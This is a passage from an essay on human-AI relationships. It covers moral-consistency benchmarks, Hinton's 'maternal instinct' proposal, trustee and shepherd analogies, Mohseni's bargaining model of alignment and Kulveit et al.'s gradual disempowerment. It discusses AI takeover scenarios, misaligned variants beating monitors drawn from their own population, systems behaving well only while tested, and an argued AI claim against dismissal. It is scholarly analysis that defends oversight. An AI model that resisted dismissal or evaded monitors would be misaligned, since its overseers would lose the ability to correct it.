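| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
| A plea to try hard, against no plea | 77% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 41% |

The models could vary the quality of their work, but they did not do detectably better work for the outcomes they had preferred in the forced choices. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices in such tests are not evidence of motives that affect behaviour elsewhere. It is also good, in this case, that the models' preferences did not affect their work. A translator who prefers one charity to another should translate equally well for both, and a model that did better work when the proceeds went to its favourite nationality would be a poor assistant.

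### Wording or reasons?

An answer can change because the question contains a new reason or because it contains new words. An adviser should respond to the first and ignore the second, except where the words are themselves a clue, as when they suggest that a child is asking. The benchmarks differ in which of the two they vary:

| Test | What varies between questions | What a change of answer suggests |
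|---|---|---|
| *SaGE* | The phrasing | Sensitivity to wording |
| *VAL-Bench* | The side that the question presupposes | Mostly sensitivity to wording, or obedience |
| Nokhiz and colleagues | The reasons, the facts and sometimes the action | Often a response to reasons |
| Value ladders | How good one option is | A response to reasons if choices rise with quality, an error if they fall |

A single consistency score cannot distinguish a good adviser from a stubborn one. Suppose model X changes its answer in 20% of pairs where only the wording differs and in 20% of pairs where a decisive fact differs. Model Y changes its answer in 2% of the first kind and 90% of the second. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, X would be marked inconsistent on 20% of pairs and Y on 46%, although Y is a much better adviser. Training a model to do well on this benchmark would make it a worse adviser.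 Stenseke and colleagues therefore have grounds for calling benchmarks that treat consistency as an unqualified good misguided and potentially counterproductive.

A fairer test would vary the wording and the reasons separately and report a figure for each. This is practical because the simulated conversations that revealed moral sycophancy already varied the order of the reasons separately from the reasons themselves. Stenseke and colleagues sketch a benchmark format that leaves room for legitimate inconsistency. Other researchers are moving from evaluating verdicts towards evaluating reasoning. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) evaluates how models reason about moral problems, and *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) recommends judging whether models are reasonable and consistent instead of whether they match a supposedly correct answer.

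### Different standards for different roles

A judge may change her holiday plans as often as she likes, but she should not give a different sentence because one lawyer worded a plea better than another. Few people would think it hypocritical to hold her to both standards. The stricter one applies when she makes decisions about other people, who can't easily go to another judge or see how she treated everyone else.

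An assistant with millions of users is in a similar position whenever it gives advice or decides what to help with. Ana isn't when she decides where to live, so the assistant can owe her a consistency that she doesn't owe it. The difference comes from what each of them is doing. If Ana were hiring, she would owe the applicants equal treatment too, just as the employer whose shortlists favoured men did.

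The strict standard should cover how the assistant treats people: whether it tells them the truth, which requests it refuses, how it handles steps they can't undo, and whether their phrasing affects any of this. The argument for that standard doesn't require the assistant to have consistent preferences in the technical sense, or to give everybody the same verdict. If a tolerant assistant helps Ana to move on Monday and to stay on Thursday, a poorly designed benchmark would record a contradiction, even though the assistant followed the same rule on both days. If it instead recommended staying to everyone in her situation, it would push many people who could reasonably choose either life towards the same one.

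The standard of justified and transparent departures allows an assistant to bend a rule for a person in trouble, as good officials sometimes do, provided that the same reason applies to other people. An assistant that never bent a rule could be cruel. But one that waives a waiting period for a parent with a sick child should waive it for the next parent in the same trouble, even if that parent explains the situation badly.

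The order and framing of a question still affect current models' answers enough to suggest that they fall short of this standard. That is a reason to keep them away from decisions where people are entitled to equal treatment until developers can show that wording makes little difference. Consistency matters much less in other uses. If Ana's niece asks the same model for help with a detective story, it is fine for it to suggest a different murderer every time.

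## What an unequal relationship between humans and AI would require

An AI assistant can owe Ana a consistency that she doesn't owe it, and a patience it will never need from her. Few friendships would survive on those terms. They make sense here because Ana and an AI system can be unequal in three ways:

- Capability: the system can read every lease in a city in an afternoon, and future systems may outthink any person or institution.
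- Vulnerability: if the move goes badly, Ana may lose her job and her father's last good years. The system has nothing comparable at stake.
- Duty: the system, or the company that runs it, owes Ana things that she doesn't owe in return.

One party can be more capable than another without the other being vulnerable to it, and people can be vulnerable to someone who is no more capable than they are. A chess program is far more capable than its opponents, but they are not vulnerable to it. A night nurse may be no cleverer than her patients, but they depend on her because they can't get out of bed. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1985 that people owe special duties to those who are especially vulnerable to their actions. On his view, if an AI system controls a patient's insulin, somebody has strong duties to that patient, even if the system is fairly stupid.

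### Why reciprocity does not carry over

Suppose Ana and her sister both often cancel visits at the last minute. Each puts up with this partly because the other puts up with it from her. If one stopped being tolerant, the other could too. Each also knows from experience what it is like to be torn.

Ana and her assistant have no such arrangement. The assistant doesn't need her to tolerate its inconsistency, and if she cancels, the company loses one subscription. Political tolerance has often depended on a similar mutual need. Catholics and Protestants in early modern Europe made peace in several places because neither side could win. The philosopher John Rawls called such a truce a modus vivendi and warned that it lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it.

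In an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", Carlsmith illustrates tolerance with law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips. Their neighbours may find this pointless, but a liberal would let them do it, just as a liberal would let Jim get drunk and watch trashy television. Carlsmith calls a wish about what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference". Liberal norms suit inconsistent people well because they don't require anyone's private choices to make sense. An assistant that wanted Ana to stop wavering only for the sake of tidiness would have a meddling preference about her life.

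Carlsmith's ethical case for these norms is that nice agents give other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake, and his practical case is that tolerant societies waste less on conflict. He says the practical benefits often depend on "broadly comparable levels of power". He thinks humans and AI systems may pass through periods of comparable power, so he doesn't dismiss those benefits. But if the gap in power becomes very large, only the ethical case remains, and it protects the weaker party only if the stronger party accepts it.

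His essay is mainly about how people should treat AI systems with different values, though its norms could also apply to how AI systems treat people. Those norms would not be enough for Ana. Neighbours can respect Jim by staying out of his living room, but an assistant that reads Ana's messages and books her travel is already involved in her private affairs, so she needs a standard for how it behaves there.

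### Parent and child

In August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". He argued that any smart AI agent would soon develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He thought people could not dominate such a system, so it would have to care about them. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

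Hinton has repeated the proposal several times. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he told a conference in Toronto that AI systems should care more about people than about themselves. His slide added that they should want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". In October 2026, he responded to the worry that an AI could rewrite its code to remove its maternal instinct. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said that a mother may want to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct, because she knows that the baby would suffer.

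This model has an advantage for inconsistent people, since a mother doesn't stop feeding a baby who screams for milk and then pushes it away. But a baby's cry only signals that something is wrong, and the mother works out what it is and decides what to do. An assistant that treated Ana's requests like this might conclude that she is only tired when she says she wants to stay with her father, and book the flight anyway.

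Parents also reshape their children, by teaching them to share, to wait and to like vegetables. They are entitled to do so partly because the children will grow up and be able to judge their upbringing. If AI systems stay far ahead of people, people will never be able to judge how the systems have reshaped them, and the systems will have a parent's authority over them permanently.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li makes a related objection. Boran (2026) reports in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* that she called instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. An adult's greater ability makes it possible to bribe a child as well as comfort one, and Boran adds that Hinton had also imagined a superintelligent AI managing people as an adult manages a three-year-old, with the equivalent of sweets.

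Other critics question the biology behind the maternal metaphor. The philosopher Paul Thagard points out that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that there is a maternal instinct to copy, because mothers often bond with their children gradually. These objections weaken the metaphor more than the proposal, which needs only lasting care of some kind. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) raises the harder problem that nobody has a reliable method of producing such care.

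Hinton contrasts a mother with an assistant by saying that "you can't fire your mother". He counts this in favour of the mother as a model, because he thinks people will be unable to fire a superintelligence whatever they call it. If he is right, they will have only its care to rely on. But people can still dismiss today's systems, and it would be rash to give up that power early because it may fail later. Other people also hold mothers to account. Courts can take a child away from a neglectful mother, and Harrison Dupré notes that Hinton himself mentioned the social pressure on mothers to care for their children.

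### Trustee and beneficiary

A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit and owes that person loyalty and care. Care means managing the property as prudently as a competent person would. Loyalty is stricter, as the English case of *Keech v Sandford* (1726) shows. A trustee held the lease of Romford Market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself. The court made him hold the new lease for the child, even though the child could not have got it otherwise. The judge feared that if trustees could take such leases for themselves, they would seldom renew them for their beneficiaries.

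An assistant under this rule could not accept a commission from Ana's relocation agency, even one that cost her nothing, because the commission would give it a reason to prefer whichever plan paid it.

Trustees owe these duties to people who change their minds, and trust law offers a useful model for balancing present and future interests. When a trust pays income to one person for life and the capital then goes to another, the trustee must be fair to both and may not run down the capital to please the first. Ana now and Ana in twenty years are the same person, but an assistant could treat her similarly by not using up her later options to satisfy her today.

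A beneficiary can also get rid of a trustee. Courts remove trustees who abuse their position. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a will had set aside shares for a young man until he was 25. He asked for them at 21, and the court let him have them. Under the rule named after this case, an adult of sound mind with an unconditional right to the property can end the trust without having to show that this is wise. Many American courts refuse to end a trust that still serves a purpose its founder cared about, such as protecting a spendthrift from himself. Legal systems differ in how far they protect people from their own changes of mind.

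The trustee model has two weaknesses. First, trustees often have discretion to decide what is good for a beneficiary, which would let an assistant choose Ana's home for her. A solicitor is a better model in this respect, because she owes similar loyalty but takes her client's instructions. Second, the trustee model relies on a court's oversight. A court can check a trustee's financial accounts, but no accounts would show whether an assistant had served Ana well by helping her to move. The court must also be one that the trustee can't outwit.

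### Shepherd and flock

*The Shepherd Test* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2026) proposes a test for superintelligent AI based on how people treat animals. A shepherd protects sheep, steers them and sometimes kills them. To pass, the AI would have to show that it cares for weaker agents, controls them, is ready to use them for its own ends, and can justify what it does.

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, a 2025 preprint, describes one possible setting, in which a capable household robot shares a home with a clumsy cleaning robot, a toy that keeps malfunctioning and a simulated pet that asks to be recharged. The capable robot earns rewards only for the state of the household. It might free the cleaning robot when it gets stuck, restrict its movements to save energy, or keep the pet away from the charger. Researchers would watch what the capable robot did and ask it why.

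The preprint also states a formal criterion. It scores the AI from 0 to 1 on using others, controlling them, caring for them without benefit to itself, and giving priority to its own survival. To pass, the AI must reach a threshold on every score. The threshold for care lies within a limited range, while the other three are well above 0.5. Suppose they are 0.7 and the threshold for care is 0.4:

| | Use | Control | Care | Self-preservation | Result |
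|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tolerant assistant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Fails |
| A decent sheep farmer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Passes |

The test fits badly with its stated purpose. Bouneffouf and colleagues write that an AI that passed would recognise and avoid the danger of "domesticating" humans, but an AI that avoided controlling weaker agents would fail. The test also doesn't score the ability to justify one's conduct, which they call crucial. It makes more sense as a warning, because they describe the ability to nurture, manipulate and use weaker agents as a potentially dangerous threshold. A high score would then be a reason to restrict a system.

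A shepherd has no reason to respect a sheep's contradictions. If half the flock runs left and half runs right, the shepherd just wants to get them all through the gate. Over many generations, farmers have bred animals that are easier to herd. An AI with the same attitude would see Ana's wavering as an inefficiency, and might find it easier to change her than to wait for her to decide.

### Humans who serve ants

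Even a well-meaning AI might be unable to follow people's wishes if its options were beyond their understanding. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, illustrates this with seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks the ants understand, such as killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies and nobody investigates it |
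| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the ant hills |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a fungus and the colonies still die |
| Give the ants information | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Act only in ways the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not make an antifungal |
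| Anything that leaves the ant hill and other "sacred concepts" alone | The ants are very safe but can never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood everything | A council guesses, and sends some ants travelling at close to the speed of light |

Conitzer finds none of these completely satisfactory. The last resembles proposals to serve idealised preferences, and he doubts that it is meaningful to ask what ants would want from advanced physics, since an ant that understood physics would be a different creature. Ana, by contrast, understands both staying and moving, and has reasons for each. But if nobody can explain an option to her, she may have no preferences about it for an AI to find, consistent or otherwise.

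A right of refusal can also do harm. If the ants could veto everything they didn't understand, they would veto the antifungal. People are better placed than ants because they can judge some things by results. Patients accept anaesthetics that even doctors can't fully explain, because independent bodies have tested them and almost everyone wakes up. But this only works if people can recognise the results.

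Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers implicitly have more modest systems in mind, such as AI that greatly exceeds people only in some respects, or AI whose reasoning people could follow with enough help. The conditions for a good relationship with such systems are worth stating, whether or not they would also work for an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants.

### Four conditions

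The three models suggest four conditions, though none of the models meets them all:

| Condition | Parent | Trustee | Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care doesn't depend on consistency | Yes | Yes | Only while the animal is useful |
| No reshaping of the weaker party | No | Mostly | No |
| The weaker party can refuse and dismiss | No | Yes, within legal limits | No |
| Outsiders check the stronger party | Yes, to some extent | Yes | Weakly, through animal welfare law |

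Between equals, it is often fair to make help depend on consistency. A removal firm may drop Ana after her third cancellation, because she can call another. But if one assistant handled her post, her bank account and her father's appointments, and it stopped helping until she chose a country, she would have to choose at a time set by the assistant. Her wavering does take up other people's time, so it is reasonable to charge her the usual cancellation fees, but not to make her father's appointments depend on her decision.

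The rule against reshaping also matters more as the gap in capability grows. Ana and her sister influence each other constantly, but each can notice and push back. If an AI could make Ana content with any outcome, her contentment would no longer be evidence that it had treated her well. The rule protects the evidence that she or anyone else would need to judge the relationship. All help changes people, and a good assistant might well make Ana more confident, so the rule can't forbid every effect. It should forbid a system from choosing its actions for their effect on what she wants, unless she has asked for that, as she did when she had it block her cigarette orders.

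The power to refuse and dismiss is the most contested condition, because inconsistent people will use it inconsistently. Ana might dismiss her assistant on Monday for reminding her of the cancellation fees and want it back on Thursday, but that is no reason to deny her the power. The rule in *Saunders v Vautier* doesn't require good reasons, and requiring her to show that her dismissals followed from stable preferences would weaken the protection for the people who most need it. Dismissal should also be practical, which it wouldn't be if she lost ten years of records by leaving. When an abrupt exit would endanger somebody, as in the middle of an operation, the system can hand over to a replacement first.

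Another objection is that the AI itself might have a claim against dismissal. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) reverse Hinton's picture and cast people as the parents. They argue that permanent control would become unacceptable if an AI became a subject, a being that thinks independently, develops its own norms and has a continuous identity. They say people should then gradually reduce their control and negotiate with it, and add that strict control could provoke conflict. Such a system, if it existed, could have a strong claim not to be destroyed or mistreated, but that wouldn't give it a right to run Ana's affairs. She could stop using it without destroying it, much as people change doctors.

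Ana also needs checks from outside the relationship, because she can't notice everything that a more capable system does. If it gently favoured moving over staying in every conversation, she might blame her own changing mood for the result. An auditor who compared a million conversations could find the pattern. Her inconsistency makes this check more important, since a manipulated change of mind looks much like an ordinary one. Auditors don't need a true set of preferences for Ana to look for hidden commissions, advice that serves the provider's profits, and users who find it hard to leave.

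### Why kindness is not enough

Suppose Ana's assistant is perfectly kind but she can't dismiss it. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that it dominates her. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. The slave of a kind master may do as he pleases all day, but only because the master lets him. Pettit later used the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, indulges her in almost everything, but under the law and customs of the time she can do little without his permission.

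Domination can harm Ana even if nobody interferes with her. If she depends on the assistant's goodwill, she has a reason to keep earning it, so she might hide her doubts and pretend to have decided. The assistant would then have made her act consistently without trying to steer her. Her freedom would also depend on the goodwill of anyone who could change the assistant, such as a developer who can replace it overnight with a less patient version.

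Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a different theory of freedom, reply that what matters is how likely interference is. If Torvald is almost certain never to interfere, they think Nora is hardly less free than a woman without a husband. On their view, an AI system whose care was reliable enough would leave Ana free. The reply has some force, since nobody can remove every possibility of interference, and a court or an auditor could interfere too. But it depends on people knowing the probability of interference. They may have years of evidence about a husband, but they would have much less about a new kind of system, especially one that could behave well while being tested. A working power to dismiss the system would limit the damage if their estimate was wrong.

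Pettit's test also separates influence from control. Hinton says the baby controls the mother, but the baby's cry works only because of the mother's instinct, and if that instinct failed, the baby could do nothing. On Pettit's account, the baby would have some protection only if other adults would notice and step in.

### A model of mutual dependence

Conditions are of little use if the stronger party can abandon them. One hope is that humans and AI will keep needing each other. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses bargaining theory to examine when a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both partners, would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI.

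In the model, humans and an AI population divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and the AI keeps 1 − x.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | The AI's capability: how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources |
| θ | Its independence: the fraction of that output it could still produce without human support |
| x̄ | The share people need in order to keep providing that support |
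| x_h | The share people need to be as well off as before AI |
| α | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |
| p | The AI's bargaining power |
| δ | The fraction of their earlier welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | The cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output |

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people have and s measures how productively they use them. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63. If AI triples their productivity, they need only a third of the resources to reach the same welfare, so x_h = 1/3.

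Consider an AI with no care for people (α = 0). It produces κ(1 − x) with their support and κθ without it, so it gains from a deal only if 1 − x > θ. People gain only if x > x_h. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists exactly when

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With x_h = 1/3 and x̄ = 0.05, the AI has a reason to treat people well only if it depends on them for more than a third of its output. Capability cancels out, so a very powerful AI that still needs people can have such a reason, while a weaker one that doesn't need them has none.

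People may not get a good deal even when one exists, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if talks failed. Suppose that failure would leave them with half their earlier welfare (δ = 0.5). As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, their welfare falls towards that level, 0.32, even if the AI depends on them completely.

People might also protect their welfare by threatening to do damage. Against a fully independent AI (θ = 1), this can keep them above their earlier welfare only if γ is greater than x_h, meaning they could destroy more than a third of its output. If that output grows faster than their ability to do damage, γ shrinks towards zero.

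Once both kinds of leverage have gone, only care is left. To leave people the share x_h, an independent AI gives up κx_h of its own output and produces human welfare of 0.63. For this to be worthwhile by its own standards, α × 0.63 must exceed (1 − α) × κx_h. Rearranged, this gives the lowest α that could be enough under any form of bargaining. Mohseni also derives the requirement when the AI has almost all the bargaining power. With x_h = 1/3, the two work out as follows:

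| Capability κ | Lowest α under any bargaining | α needed if the AI has nearly all the power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Both figures approach 1 as capability grows. Their individual values mean little because they depend on the units used to measure each side's welfare, and Mohseni relies only on the limit.

A population of well-aligned AIs might not stay aligned. Suppose AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a third of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing, so the misaligned ones spread faster unless penalties take at least a third of their resources on average. If monitors detect 80% of misaligned variants and remove 60% of the resources of those detected, the average loss is 48% and the misaligned variants die out. If monitors detect only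 50%, the average loss is 30% and the misaligned variants take over.

The result changes if the monitors come from the same AI population, because detection then falls as misaligned variants become more common. With the same 80% and 60%, misaligned variants die out if they start below about 31% of the population and take over if they start above it. This is a good reason to place checks outside both the pair and the family of systems being checked.

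### How far to trust the model

The approach to 1 depends on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that each extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to the AI relative to its value to people. If human productivity rises as fast as capability, the requirements stay at their κ = 1 values of 0.35 and 0.48. Of the 16,384 parameter combinations Mohseni tested, 42% required an α between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability, and none did when that value didn't grow. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show how strongly the result depends on this premise. This dependence also gives developers a reason to build systems whose goals can be satisfied.

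Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that an AI's independence and bargaining power increase with its capability. But new kinds of human work could keep an AI dependent on people. The rule for how variants spread may also be wrong, since developers choose which systems to copy, and customers may prefer systems that treat them well. The model treats such choices as sanctions but doesn't predict how strong those sanctions will be.

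The most important assumption for people like Ana is that humanity has a single measure of welfare, which rises with humanity's share of resources. This is false as a claim about what people want, but it is more reasonable as a claim about resources, since people with conflicting or changing wishes can usually do more with a larger share.

But the model doesn't account for an AI that changes what people want. If a system made people content with very little, the share they needed would fall, and it would look easier to keep them as well off as before. A rule against reshaping people's wants would have to come from outside the model. Mohseni considers a system that pursues a proxy for human welfare instead of welfare itself, and proves that its effective alignment is lower. An assistant that served a tidied-up version of Ana could fall short in this way.

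Treating humanity as one party also hides differences in power. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control something that the AI needs, such as computer chips. These people need no alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92, while everyone else needs an α of 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5. This gap results from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose. Ana is in this second group, and an AI population loses almost nothing when she cancels a subscription. She can protect herself from one assistant by dismissing it, but people would need to act together, through law or collective bargaining, to have leverage over AI in general.

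Another result supports Pettit's point that welfare isn't everything. Suppose people value being able to correct the AI so highly that no gain in consumption could make up for losing this power entirely. Then an AI with nearly all the bargaining power must care about them to some degree, even if its goals are modest. The required α is ρg/(ρg + c), where ρ measures how readily people would use their control to correct the AI, g is the value of its goal and c is the weight people give to control. An AI must therefore care more about people to accept oversight that works better. With g = 1 and c = 0.5, the required α rises from 0.17 when ρ is 0.1 to 0.64 when ρ is 0.9.

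### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) raises a similar worry without assuming that any AI has goals of its own. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems have depended on human work, which has given them an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, that incentive would weaken, and people would have less money to influence these systems with. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would also need its citizens' consent less.

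The decline could be relative or absolute. In the milder version, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. This is compatible with Mohseni's model, in which enough care can replace leverage, because Mohseni's α describes the AI population as a whole, including how it divides resources. Even if a million assistants were each loyal to their own user, the economy around them could stop needing any of those users. Ana's assistant might handle her application faultlessly and still be unable to help, because the employer has given the job to a machine.

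The argument relies on a historical claim that is hard to test. Many societies support pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work, which suggests that usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people. But pensioners vote, many of them have savings, and their working children care what happens to them. No society has yet had to support a population in which hardly anyone's work was needed. Kulveit and colleagues say the importance of society's dependence on human work is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

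They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that hand decisions over to AI. Waiting for inconsistent people is a form of oversight, and it puts a firm at a similar disadvantage. An assistant that keeps three plans open for Ana uses more time and money than one that nudges her towards the cheapest. If customers can't see the nudging, the cheaper, less tolerant product may spread, just as the misaligned variants do in Mohseni's model.

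A company that wanted to be tolerant would therefore need some assurance that its rivals had to be tolerant too. Laws could provide it by giving every user the right to leave with their records, forbidding hidden commissions, and requiring audits by people who don't depend on the systems they inspect. Mohseni argues that such commitments are most likely to work if people make them while they still have leverage, since later terms would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Someone would still have to enforce the laws. If AI systems eventually do that too, people will again depend on whether the enforcers care about them and whether anyone can dismiss the enforcers.
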